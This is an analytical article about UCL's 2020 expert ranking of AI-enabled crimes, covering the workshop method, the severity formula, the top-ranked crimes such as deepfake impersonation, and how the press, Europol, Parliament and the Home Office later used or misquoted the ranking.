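# The UCL Dawes Centre's 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes: reception, policy influence and accuracy

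## How the 2020 ranking was made and what it found

In August 2020 four researchers at University College London (UCL), Matthew Caldwell, Jerone Andrews, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, published *AI-enabled future crime* in the journal *Crime Science*. The paper ranked crimes that artificial intelligence (AI) might make possible or easier over the next 15 years. They ranked what they called audio/video impersonation first. This is the use of fake sound or footage of a real person to commit fraud, get into secure systems or discredit a public figure.

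The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at UCL funded the 2020 ranking. The Centre studies how changes in technology, society or the environment could create new kinds of crime, and what to do about them, according to Greatrix (2020) in *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post for the Police Foundation. A charity, the Dawes Trust, funded the Centre and in 2016 gave £3.7 million for a professorship of future crime, according to the broadcaster Nick Ross. In its accounts to June 2025, the Dawes Trust (2025) scheduled its last payments to the Centre for the following twelve months and said it planned to close in 2026.

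A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, with "fake". Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, separated targeted deepfakes, which imitate a known person, from untargeted ones, such as an invented face. Impersonation requires the targeted kind. Voice cloning imitates a particular person's voice. A model learns patterns from recordings of the speaker, often alongside a written transcript, and can then speak any text its user types. A few audio samples can be enough for a realistic clone. The UCL paper gave much of the credit for convincing fakes to generative adversarial networks, in which one system produces fake material and a second looks for flaws in it, so that both improve.

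### The workshop

The 2020 ranking relied on expert elicitation, the collection of structured judgements from knowledgeable people where data are missing, because nobody can count crimes that have not happened yet. In *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues at the Dawes Centre (2026) argued that police records may best show which new methods offenders have taken up, while expert exercises may be better suited to opportunities further in the future, some of which offenders may never use.

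The researchers first collected examples of AI and crime from academic papers, the news, and fiction and popular culture, which they took as a sign of current anxieties. They sorted the examples by the part AI played. In some, criminals defeated an AI system, for instance by breaking into a device locked with facial recognition. In others, AI prevented a crime, such as fraudulent trading, or helped to commit one, such as blackmail with a deepfake video. An example could belong to more than one category. An act did not have to be illegal already, because the researchers assumed that laws could adapt.

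A two-day residential workshop in February 2019 used this material. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, 7 from the private sector and 10 from the public sector. The public-sector group included people from the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the College of Policing, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The private organisations included iProov, which sells face verification, and the British Retail Consortium. Most delegates worked in the UK; three from the private sector came from Poland.

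After an introduction to AI, the workshop covered four themes: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and ways of beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software. Each session opened with a briefing on the technology and its possible criminal uses. The delegates then split into six groups of four to six people, each with a mix of backgrounds, and rated the crimes from the briefing and any others they had come up with.

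They rated every crime on four dimensions. Harm covered damage to victims or to society, including terror. Profit meant achieving the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or damage to someone's reputation. Achievability was how feasible the crime would be, given the state of the technology and practical obstacles such as obtaining data. Defeatability is a misleading name, because a high score meant that the crime would be hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

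The organisers told the groups to keep these judgements separate. A group judging harm had to assume that the crime would succeed, and could not mark it down for being unlikely. This matters because a crime can rate high on one dimension and low on another. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (Trozze, Kamps and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Dawes Centre exercise on cryptocurrency fraud. Experts rated pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a coin and then sell it, among the most profitable and feasible frauds, but considered them the least harmful.

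The groups rated the crimes using a simple form of Q-sorting, a method of ranking items by placing them on a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. Each group had four grids, one per dimension, and wrote each crime on a sticky note. A grid had 16 places in seven columns, which held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. Depending on the grid, the right-hand end was for the crimes that were most harmful, most profitable for the criminal, easiest to carry out or hardest to stop. Because the last column had only one place, a group had to decide which crime was the most harmful, but it could leave the middling ones roughly sorted. Delegates could move notes as later sessions introduced new crimes.

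The method gives relative scores. A crime at the far right of the harm grid was more harmful, in that group's opinion, than the others on the grid, but its position does not show how many victims or how much money the group had in mind.

### From grids to a severity score

After the workshop, the authors scored the columns from -3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes they judged similar, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged each crime's scores across the groups. With only six groups, they had too little data to study disagreement in detail, so they reported only the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the groups' scores. They then standardised the averages within each dimension, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harm score of 1 therefore means that a crime is one standard deviation more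 harmful than the average crime on the list.

To get from four numbers to one, they used this formula:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for how likely an offender would be to carry the crime out successfully, and the second for how bad the result would be. The ranking is meant to identify crimes that are both likely and damaging, so it uses the smaller of the two sums. A very high sum cannot make up for a low one, so a catastrophic crime that hardly anyone could commit stays low on the list, as does an easy crime that does little damage.

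Two crimes with invented numbers show the effect.

| Invented example | Harm | Profit | Harm + profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Achievability + defeatability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | -1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Crime B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Crime A is far more harmful than Crime B and easier to commit. But it is easy to stop, and its defeatability of -1.0 lowers its likelihood sum to 0.4, which becomes its severity. Crime B is only slightly above average on every dimension, but it ranks higher, with a severity of 0.6. Adding up all four dimensions would reverse the order, with 2.6 for A and 1.4 for B. The choice of formula therefore affects the ranking, and the authors described theirs as only broadly indicative.

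Within each sum, a strong score can still make up for a weak one, so a crime that is easy to stop can rank high if it is easy enough to commit.

To avoid false precision, the paper sorted the crimes into eight levels instead of publishing a strict order from first to last. Most crimes fell in the middle levels and few at either end. The paper discussed them in three broader groups of high, medium and low concern.

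### The six crimes of high concern

The authors described the ratings of the top six crimes roughly as follows.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability (high = hard to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio/video impersonation | high | high, but the lowest of its four | high | high |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | high | moderate | high | low |
| Tailored phishing | just above average | high | high | high |
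| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | high | high | lower | high |
| Large-scale blackmail | average | high | fairly low | high |
| AI-authored fake news | above average | below average | above average | above average |

Impersonation was the only crime to score highly on all four dimensions, so both of its sums were high. The authors reasoned that people readily believe what they see and hear. Software could already fake a person reading a fixed script, and the authors expected that it would later be able to fake one holding a conversation. Delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, telephoning to ask for access to a secure system, or releasing a fake video of a public figure behaving disgracefully. Greatrix noted that criminals in Mexico had already tried the first of these, using actors to play the relatives.

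Impersonation also looked very hard to stop. Algorithms had had some success in detecting fakes, but the authors thought this might not last, and fake material can spread through many uncontrolled routes. Changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence, but the obvious change, a general distrust of recordings, does harm of its own. Once the public knows that some footage is fake, genuine footage becomes easier to discredit, which weakens criminal investigations and political institutions. The authors counted this as an indirect harm of the crime, in addition to the fraud or the damaged reputation.

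Impersonation scored lowest on profit of the four measures, but not because of cost, since the authors thought it needed little investment. They expected impersonators who wanted money to find individuals easier targets than institutions, which presumably limits the takings from each attempt. Impersonators who targeted society as a whole could not be sure of having any effect. Later cases can test the forecast that individuals would be easier targets than institutions.

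Driverless vehicles were on the list because terrorists could use them as weapons. A lone attacker might direct many vehicles at once without having to recruit drivers. Fully autonomous cars were not yet available, and an attacker would have to override their safety systems, but delegates still rated the crime as highly achievable. They also thought it fairly easy to stop, because barriers and traffic restrictions would work as they do against ordinary vehicles. When the scores were added, the high achievability score offset the low defeatability score, which would otherwise have pushed the crime down the list.

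Phishing uses messages that seem to come from a trusted body, such as a bank, to obtain passwords or install malicious software. Criminals at the time mostly sent the same message to huge numbers of people and relied on the tiny fraction who responded. The authors expected AI to tailor each message to its recipient, using details from social networks, and to vary the wording automatically to learn what worked. AI could also help blackmailers target many people individually. Traditional blackmailers have to work to find a secret that someone would pay to hide, while AI could search many people's emails or browsing histories for weak points at once. Blackmail is hard to stop because victims are reluctant to come forward, but the large-scale version needs a lot of data and a combination of AI techniques, which lowered its achievability.

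Attacks on AI-controlled systems could cause power failures, gridlock or a breakdown in food supply, and complex control systems are difficult to defend completely. However, an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the system, or even access to it, which counted against this crime in the ranking. Fake news scored low on profit because it is hard to make money from. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI had built a text generator, GPT-2, that it thought might be too dangerous to release, which gave some support to the view that fake news was achievable.

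### The rest of the list

Eight crimes fell into the medium group. They included criminals getting hold of military robots, autonomous drones used as weapons, and cyberattacks that learn to probe many systems at once. Delegates thought data poisoning, or corrupting the data an AI system learns from, was harmful but hard to achieve, because people watch widely used data closely. They considered "market bombing", the deliberate use of trading patterns to disrupt financial markets, potentially very damaging but too difficult and expensive for most offenders. "Snake oil", the sale of bogus products as AI, is easier because it needs no working technology, but education and due diligence should defeat it. The other two crimes were tricking face recognition and "online eviction", or shutting someone out of essential online services.

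The six crimes of low concern were the exploitation of biases in algorithms, burglar robots small enough to fit through a letterbox, the evasion of AI detection by police, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, and the forgery of art or music. Forgery came last. AI could imitate a painter's style in a digital image, but it is much harder to produce a physical canvas that an auction house would accept as genuine. "AI-enabled future crime" acknowledges that stalking is extremely damaging to its victims, but it had a low harm score because it targets one person at a time. Throughout the exercise, delegates tended to rate severe harm to individuals below lesser or vaguer harm to large numbers of people.

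The paper's abstract and its account of the ratings give 18 categories of threat, but the paper describes 20 crimes, of which six are of high concern, eight medium and six low. The press used 20, the number in UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The six crimes of high concern are the same on either count.

In a separate chart, *AI-enabled future crime* plots how hard each crime would be to defeat against how much harm it would do. Most of the top-ranked crimes were rated both very harmful and hard to defeat. The authors thought that the best crimes to spend money on were probably those that are very harmful but comparatively easy to defeat. Going by the ratings, these include driverless vehicles and attack drones but not audio/video impersonation.

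## How the press, police, governments and researchers used the ranking

News of the ranking spread mainly through a press release that UCL issued on 4 August 2020, the day the paper came out. The release was accurate about the results. UCL explained the four criteria in plain words, named all six crimes of high concern and gave the reason stalking ranked low. It also mentioned that some of the crimes came from fiction and popular culture. But it did not say when the workshop had taken place, so readers could not tell that the ratings were already about eighteen months old.

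UCL's press release also left out the authors' doubts about their method. In the paper, they call the results "necessarily speculative" and say they reflect the delegates' knowledge and priorities. They thought that current events, especially worries about disinformation and election interference, had influenced the discussions, and that some of these worries might prove "transient or parochial". The crimes were hard to compare because they varied so much in scale and detail, and the authors were unsure how much weight to give each of the four dimensions. A press release has little room for this, but one sentence would have warned journalists that the order was a matter of judgement.

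The headline of UCL's press release put "deepfakes" first, whereas the delegates had put audio/video impersonation first, and this change of wording mattered later. Deepfakes are a technology with many uses besides impersonation, and the delegates had not rated all of those uses together. Blackmailers might use fake evidence, for instance, but the list ranked blackmail separately. It did not include sexual deepfakes.

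The release also described the delegates as 31 people "with an expertise in AI". The organisers had invited them for their interest and expertise in AI and future crime, and they included police, civil servants and a retail trade body. The next sentence of the release mentioned the police, the government and security agencies, but many journalists repeated only the first description.

### The news reports

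The science site Phys.org ran UCL's press release word for word and credited the university. Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime over the next 15 years* is nearly identical to the release and adds no reporting. Science 2.0's *'Deepfakes' Are The Most Worrisome Form Of Artificial Intelligence For Terrorism* (2020) is a shorter version without the quotations. It links to the paper but does not identify the experts. It adds only a comparison between bogus AI products and the $35 billion trade in supplements and alternative medicine.

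The Next Web's *Deepfakes are the most worrying AI crime, researchers warn* called the delegates "31 AI experts", as did Verdict. Tech Wire Asia's *Deepfakes are ranked the biggest AI threat by experts* used the same phrase, in a sentence so close to The Next Web's that it probably came from there. Tech Wire Asia's headline also dropped the word "crime", which made a comparison of crimes look like one of everything that might go wrong with AI.

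The phrase "AI experts" is misleading because the ranking drew on more than technical knowledge of AI. Someone who builds AI systems can say whether a crime is technically feasible, but a police officer or fraud specialist may know more about how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers put people from different backgrounds in every group.

Some outlets added material that was not in the press release. The Next Web mentioned cases in which fake audio had helped criminals steal millions of dollars, and a Facebook competition to detect deepfakes, after which researchers admitted that the problem was still unsolved. It also pointed out that few of the fears about deepfakes had come true so far.

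ZDNet's *Evil AI* made more use of the paper than the others. It described how driverless vehicles could deliver explosives. It also said that military robots and data poisoning, alarming as they sound, ranked in the middle of the list because the researchers thought such crimes were too difficult to commit on a large scale for now, or easy to manage. That explanation is roughly right for data poisoning, but for military robots the paper mostly stresses how little anyone outside the armed forces knows about them.

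ZDNet also made mistakes. Its headline referred to 20 crimes that AI "will create", but the paper was about crimes that AI might make possible. Its "complete ranking" has only 19 entries because it omits the exploitation of biases in algorithms. It reported that the researchers expected "crime as a service" (the sale of criminal techniques to other offenders) to accompany denial-of-service attacks (which overload a website with traffic), but the paper does not connect the two.

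ZDNet and The Next Web both illustrated the threat with a video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed drunk. The video was real footage slowed down, so it is weak evidence about deepfakes. ZDNet also gave a better example, a video of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other, which the campaign group Future Advocacy had made with AI during the 2019 general election.

Companies also found the ranking useful for promoting their products. Verdict quoted Joe Bloemendaal of Mitek, a firm that sells identity checks, who said the report showed that deepfakes had moved beyond the dark corners of the internet. The report could not have shown this, because the delegates were forecasting crimes and nobody had measured how common deepfakes were. Bloemendaal also predicted that fraudsters would use fake identities to open bank accounts, which identity checks are meant to prevent.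 Similarly, *Deepfakes declared top AI threat*, a biometrics trade story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, mentioned the suggestion that biometrics might be society's best protection before reporting the ranking. The UCL team had been much less hopeful about technical defences.

Unusually, Jack Clark gave the date of the workshop when he covered the ranking in *Import AI 210*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, noted that some crimes requiring good text generation had ranked as fairly hard to achieve, and wondered how much had changed since the workshop, given new language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

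He was partly wrong about the ratings. Delegates had rated tailored phishing high for achievability, and fake news above average. His description fits large-scale blackmail better, although the paper did not attribute that crime's lower score to text generation. But he was right to ask about the delay, because achievability depends on the state of the technology. The delegates rated the crimes the same week OpenAI announced GPT-2, more than a year before GPT-3.

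### How Europol cited the ranking

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, published a report on deepfakes by its Innovation Lab. The introduction to Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) mentions the UCL ranking, and the footnote leads to the press release instead of the paper. A security trade site then covered Europol's report. Its article, iHLS's *Europol on to Next Challenge*, opens with the ranking and attributes Europol's description of it directly to UCL. The claim changed along the way:

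| Source | What came top, and of what |
|---|---|
| The paper, 2020 | Audio/video impersonation is the most concerning of the AI-enabled crimes considered |
| UCL, press release, 2020 | Deepfakes are the most serious AI crime threat |
| Europol, 2022 | Deepfake technology is one of the biggest threats faced by society today |
| iHLS | Deepfake technology has become one of the biggest threats faced by society today, according to UCL |

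The largest change is between the second row and the third. The delegates had compared AI-enabled crimes only with one another, so they had not considered whether deepfakes were more dangerous than war, disease or even ordinary burglary. They were also looking up to 15 years ahead, while Europol wrote about "today". The release gives both the 15-year period and the limit to crime and terrorism, so Europol could have relied on it without making this mistake.

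Europol's concern about deepfakes also came from three foresight exercises held by its Innovation Lab, in which more than 80 law enforcement experts discussed the trends and technologies they expected to affect their work until 2030. The experts considered deepfakes, and the difficulty of detecting them, one of the most worrying technological trends. They were especially concerned about disinformation and its effects on public debate and social cohesion. Like the UCL authors, they also expected criminals to sell deepfake tools to each other.

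These exercises offer some support for the UCL result, because a larger group of police specialists had a similar worry. The support is limited because both groups could by then have read the same alarming stories about deepfakes. The exercises also make it unlikely that the ranking had much effect on Europol, because they provided the initial input for its report. Europol then added desk research, expert consultation and material from partner organisations. For its list of crimes that deepfakes could assist, it relied on a 2020 report that it had written with the security company Trend Micro and a United Nations crime research institute. The argument of the Europol report does not depend on its sentence about UCL.

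### The route into British policy

The UCL researchers wanted to influence policy. Shane Johnson, then director of the Dawes Centre, said in the press release that policymakers needed warning of future crimes so that they could act before new "crime harvests" occurred. UCL published a policy briefing alongside the paper, and in September 2020 the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, published Greatrix's blog post. She worked in the Policy Impact Unit of UCL's own department for science and public policy, so the post shows UCL promoting its research rather than a police body taking it up independently. However, she restored the warning that the results were speculative.

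UCL was well placed to reach the police. According to UCL's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, submitted to the 2021 national assessment of university research, the College of Policing used UCL's reviews of crime prevention as the basis for its What Works Centre, which collects evidence on how to reduce crime. The College, the Home Office and the National Crime Agency had also each sent someone to the 2019 workshop.

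Staff from organisations in the ranking's intended audience had helped to produce its ratings, which makes its influence harder to measure. If the Home Office later worried about deepfakes, it may have got that concern from the ranking, or its staff may have brought it to the workshop.

Influence on policy can be traced only through a document or decision that names the study or can be shown to have drawn on it. A mention alone is weak evidence of influence, because politicians and officials often cite research to support what they already believe.

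The clearest mention of the ranking in Parliament came on 22 January 2024, when Dean Russell, then Conservative MP for Watford, led a House of Commons debate on AI scams. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), he cited the Dawes Centre's work to show that he was "not a lone voice". He said that it had put impersonation at the top of its crimes of high concern, along with tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail. He did not mention the other three of the six crimes in that category, which are less relevant to scams. He then cited a 2023 report on voice cloning by the security company McAfee and described recent cases, including a Canadian couple who lost 21,000 Canadian dollars to a caller using a clone of their son's voice. Russell cited the Dawes Centre again in an article on his website, where he wrote that the Commons had never before held a debate specifically on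 AI scams.

Russell asked the government to consider requiring a label on any AI meant to pass as human, and to support detection software that would work like an antivirus program. He also wanted banks and insurers to protect victims, and families to agree on codewords. None of these proposals came from the ranking, which was not intended to develop countermeasures.

Saqib Bhatti, the minister who replied, did not mention the UCL study. He pointed to the Online Safety Act 2023, the government's fraud strategy and a voluntary agreement with technology companies, and said officials were looking into ways to detect and label AI-generated content. It was an adjournment debate, in which an MP raises a subject and a minister answers, but the House does not vote on any proposal.

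### Two Home Office projects

Two later projects at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, are good tests of the study's influence because their aims were so similar. For the first, the ministry commissioned its Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a unit that brings in outside expertise, to find out how criminals could use AI products. ACE's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*, published in October 2025, describes reports on image and video generators, chatbots, voice cloners and data analysis tools. ACE also sends a monthly newsletter about new products to more than 350 people in policing and law enforcement.

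Like the UCL team, ACE tried to identify threats before criminals acted on them. Some of the subjects it studied match crimes near the top of the ranking. Voice cloners can be used for impersonation, and data tools can help criminals find victims and tailor messages to them. However, ACE started from products already on the market, and the UCL workshop started from crimes that people could imagine. ACE does not mention the UCL study in its account of the project.

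The second project concerns deepfake detection. In June 2024 the Home Office ran a Deepfake Challenge, which asked companies and other organisations for ideas. The minister Feryal Clark said in a written answer in January 2025 that the science department had led the Deepfake Detection Challenge jointly with the Home Office to assess existing capabilities and find new solutions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By February 2026 the government had launched a framework for testing detection tools on problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images, and had funded a detection event hosted by Microsoft with more than 350 participants.

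The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* describes the framework and the Microsoft event, and justifies both by the growth in deepfakes. It estimates that people shared around eight million in 2025, up from half a million in 2023. It does not mention the ranking either.

UCL's results may have reached the Home Office indirectly. PA Consulting's *Deepfakes*, a response to the 2024 challenge, cites Europol's report, which had cited UCL. But *Deepfakes* cites the report for its general prediction that deepfakes will have far-reaching effects on crime and policing, not for its sentence about the ranking, so the citation does not show that UCL's results reached the Home Office by that route.

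The Home Office's attention to sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, which were not among the 20 crimes, also suggests that it was not working from the ranking. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, also described how people had shared deepfake pornography, mostly of women, and how the Online Safety Act had made this a crime.

The other is the decision to fund detection. An official following the paper's advice on spending would have looked first at harmful crimes that are easier to defeat than impersonation. The paper did not recommend funding detection, though there may have been good reasons to do so, particularly once deepfakes had become common.

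Europol's report and Russell's speech cite the study as background, while the Home Office projects only address the same concerns. None of these documents connects a law, a spending decision or a police operation to the ranking. Officials who attended the workshop may have used what they learned there without citing it, but this would leave no public trace.

### Use by researchers

Academics have also cited the UCL paper, sometimes only in passing. *The New Actor*, published in *Criminology, Criminal Justice, Law & Society*, argues that AI is becoming a fourth actor in criminal justice, alongside the offender, the victim and the justice system. It cites the UCL paper, together with other works, for the general point that AI can strengthen or weaken criminals' capabilities. Its argument does not depend on which crime ranked first.

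*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) also lists the ranking in its references. The entry comes between works on beneficial uses of AI-generated characters and a study of phishing, so the ranking was probably cited where the paper moves from good uses of the technology to criminal ones. The ranking could only give a reason for the study, since finding out whether people can recognise a fake face takes experiments.

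The Dawes Centre reused the workshop's format in a later exercise on cryptocurrency fraud, where experts again judged how harmful, profitable and feasible each crime would be. In an article on police technology, Bowers and Johnson, both professors at UCL, argued that assessments of this kind will need more expert opinion because "hard data" will rarely be available. Johnson had directed the centre that funded the ranking, so their argument does not show that outsiders had adopted its approach. Bowers and Johnson also suggested surveying the public and holding focus groups with citizen panels, which would bring in people who had no part in the 2019 workshop.

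## What an expert ranking can and cannot show

UCL's ranking records what worried 31 people in February 2019 and roughly how they compared those worries. The paper presents the ranking as a "snapshot of prevailing concerns", and its account of the workshop gives good reasons to read it that way.

Some of the crimes were much broader than others. "AI-assisted stalking" also covered coercive relationships, domestic abuse and gaslighting, while "burglar bots" covered only one type of small robot. Delegates gave lower ratings to the evasion of AI detection partly because it was poorly defined. The dimensions were vague too. The authors acknowledged that the "profit" of a terrorist attack is not really comparable with that of embezzlement, but both went on the same grid. They thought the coarse columns reduced the problem, since groups only had to place each crime roughly.

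Delegates had other news in mind besides the announcement of GPT-2. They linked stalking to a current story about apps that helped repressive societies enforce social norms. The paper's discussion of driverless vehicles begins with the vehicle attacks of 2016 and 2017 in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. People tend to think an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so these attacks may have raised the rating for driverless vehicles. But news coverage did not guarantee a high rating, since delegates did not rate stalking highly.

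The reasons behind the ratings are less certain than the ratings. The scores came from the grids, but the organisers kept no systematic record of the discussions and relied on their own impressions to explain the delegates' thinking.

### Who rated the crimes, and how

The organisers invited the delegates rather than sampling them from a defined population of experts, so there is no way to calculate a margin of error. Another 31 people might have produced a different order, but the 2019 workshop had no second panel for comparison. Repeating the exercise with different people would help to show how much the order depends on who takes part. In *The Future of Biotechnology Crime*, Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2022) ran parallel studies, one with traditional experts, such as national security professionals, and one with non-traditional experts.

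One delegate came from the face-verification company iProov, which could benefit from public concern about impersonation. This is a reason for caution but not evidence of bias. If all six groups rated impersonation and the delegate persuaded one of them to move it a whole column to the right, the average would have risen by only a sixth of a column. Some attendees gave presentations, so the delegate could have influenced other groups too. But a company selling a defence against impersonation has little to gain from a finding that the crime is very hard to stop.

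The authors had more influence than any one delegate. They chose the themes, suggested many of the crimes, gave the briefings and decided afterwards which crimes to merge. Three of them had also written a paper on images that fool face-based identity checks. That interest did not obviously affect the results, since tricking face recognition ended up in the medium group.

Joint ratings also hid disagreement. If three members of a group thought a crime very harmful and two thought it trivial, the grid showed only the position they settled on. *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, a later Dawes Centre exercise by Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, avoided this. In the first of its two workshops, 27 people rated crimes in shared virtual worlds individually and anonymously, and also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers could see that the group fell short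 of consensus on how easy child grooming would be because two people had rated it unachievable. One of the two had no confidence in the answer, and without that person the group would have met the threshold for consensus.

The grid had only 16 places, but the final list had 18 or 20 crimes, so every group must have left at least two off each grid. Some averages must therefore come from fewer than six groups. A crime's position also depended on which others were on the grid, because a moderately harmful crime would move to the right if a group had left out a worse one. The columns also could not show large differences, so if a group thought one crime a hundred times more harmful than the next, the two notes might still be only one column apart.

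### The effect of the formula

The first section showed that adding all four scores would reverse the order of two invented crimes: A, which is very harmful but easy to stop, and B, which is slightly above average on everything. Multiplying the two sums would also reverse it.

| Rule | Crime A | Crime B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two sums (the paper's rule) | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
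| All four scores added together | 2.6 | 1.4 | A |
| The two sums multiplied | 0.88 | 0.48 | A |

Someone worried about rare disasters might prefer to add all the scores, which would probably have helped crimes such as market bombing.

Analysts usually calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would cause. Multiplication does not work with standardised scores, because below-average scores are negative. A crime with -2 on both sums would get a score of 4, which would put an unlikely, harmless crime at the top of the list.

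Impersonation scored highly on all four dimensions, so it would stay near the top under any of the three rules. The order further down depends more on which rule is used.

### The case against expert rankings

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. His results show that expertise alone is not a good enough reason to trust a forecast. But his experts forecast political and economic events, so police officers and computer scientists are not necessarily as bad at judging crimes.

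Another objection is that rough categories can make risks hard to compare. Many organisations use risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can put hazards in the wrong order.

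Suppose a risk matrix counts any probability above 50% as high and any loss above £50 million as severe. A 55% chance of losing £55 million then ranks above a 45% chance of losing £95 million, although the expected loss is about £30 million for the first and £43 million for the second. Both losses count as severe, but only the first has a high probability.

Cox found that risk matrices could be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Crime may often follow this pattern. On the UCL list, for example, data poisoning and market bombing were potentially very harmful but hard to carry out. The ranking has finer gradations than a risk matrix because it averages over several groups. But like a matrix, it starts from relative positions instead of measured quantities, so the same kind of error is possible.

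Group discussion has its own risks. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues list groupthink and anchoring among them. Groupthink happens when people go along with a group instead of questioning it, and anchoring happens when an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it. They warn that experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures in background material, and recommend holding such material back until everyone has made a first private estimate.

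Contrary to the guide's advice, the UCL organisers briefed delegates before each round of rating. They had a practical reason, since a retail specialist could hardly rate data poisoning without knowing what it was. But the examples in the briefings may have made some crimes seem more plausible than others. The organisers did follow some of the guide's other advice by mixing people from different backgrounds and having each group work independently.

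These are criticisms of methods, and published criticism of the UCL ranking itself is hard to find. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), for instance, cites the ranking to support the statement that people exploit AI to commit crime, although a workshop on possible crimes is weak evidence of what criminals are doing.

Other researchers have criticised speculation about AI and crime more generally. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes an "abundance of literature speculating about the harms" of deepfakes. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that scenarios of AI systems breaking loose and seizing infrastructure distract from the more ordinary ways cybercriminals use AI. This second criticism does not fit the UCL ranking well, because its top-ranked crimes have human offenders and mostly familiar aims, such as fraud and blackmail.

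### The case for ranking anyway

The best defence of the workshop is that little other evidence was available. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the academic literature, and its main evidence that such crime was possible came from two experiments. In one, researchers used machine learning to write phishing messages tailored to individual social media users. In the other, trading programs in a simulated market learned to manipulate prices with false orders. The literature search returned no significant results for nine areas of crime, including money laundering.

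King and colleagues disregarded speculation that had no scientific or empirical support. This makes their claims easier to defend, but it also means their review can miss crimes that nobody has tried or studied. The UCL team wanted to include such crimes, so they needed people's imagination and judgement.

Better data have been slow to arrive. In March 2025, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) still called for a new taskforce in the National Crime Agency to gather data from across UK law enforcement on criminals' use of AI. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. These posts are much better evidence of what offenders do, but most of the generative AI tools in the study did not exist in 2019. The posts also provide little evidence about crimes that nobody has discussed yet.

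Q-sorting was a sensible choice for such uncertain questions because delegates only had to compare crimes with one another, not estimate the probability of each. Few could have honestly said whether the chance of a drone attack was 3% or 4%.

### Methods that use probabilities

Other methods use numerical estimates and are designed to control the errors in them. In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), experts first study a precisely worded question and answer it privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They then compare their answers with the other experts' answers, discuss the differences and privately answer again. They don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

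The answers can be checked later. If an expert is 70% confident that each of ten ranges contains the true value, about seven of them should. If only three do, the expert was overconfident.

Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, tests experts before relying on them. The experts give ranges as answers to questions from their own field, and only the organisers know the correct answers. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and informative get more weight when the organisers combine the answers to the real questions. The metaverse study instead weighted answers by people's own confidence. If one person rates a crime 8 with a confidence of 9, and another rates it 2 with a confidence of 1, the weighted average is 7.4 instead of 5. This weighting helps only if more confident people know more.

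Researchers have since used IDEA to study AI-enabled crime. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts were shown the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. This question is much narrower than any at the UCL workshop, but the answer is a number that an analyst can use in a larger calculation.

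Eliciting probabilities from experts takes a lot of time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model of one type of ransomware attack required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, or 30 to 40 in two days. Rating 20 crimes on four dimensions would take 80 questions, so the UCL team could have used IDEA only by shortening the list, dividing it between groups or holding a longer exercise. Using probabilities also wouldn't have solved the problem of who takes part, since the ransomware study relied on nine experts chosen for convenience.

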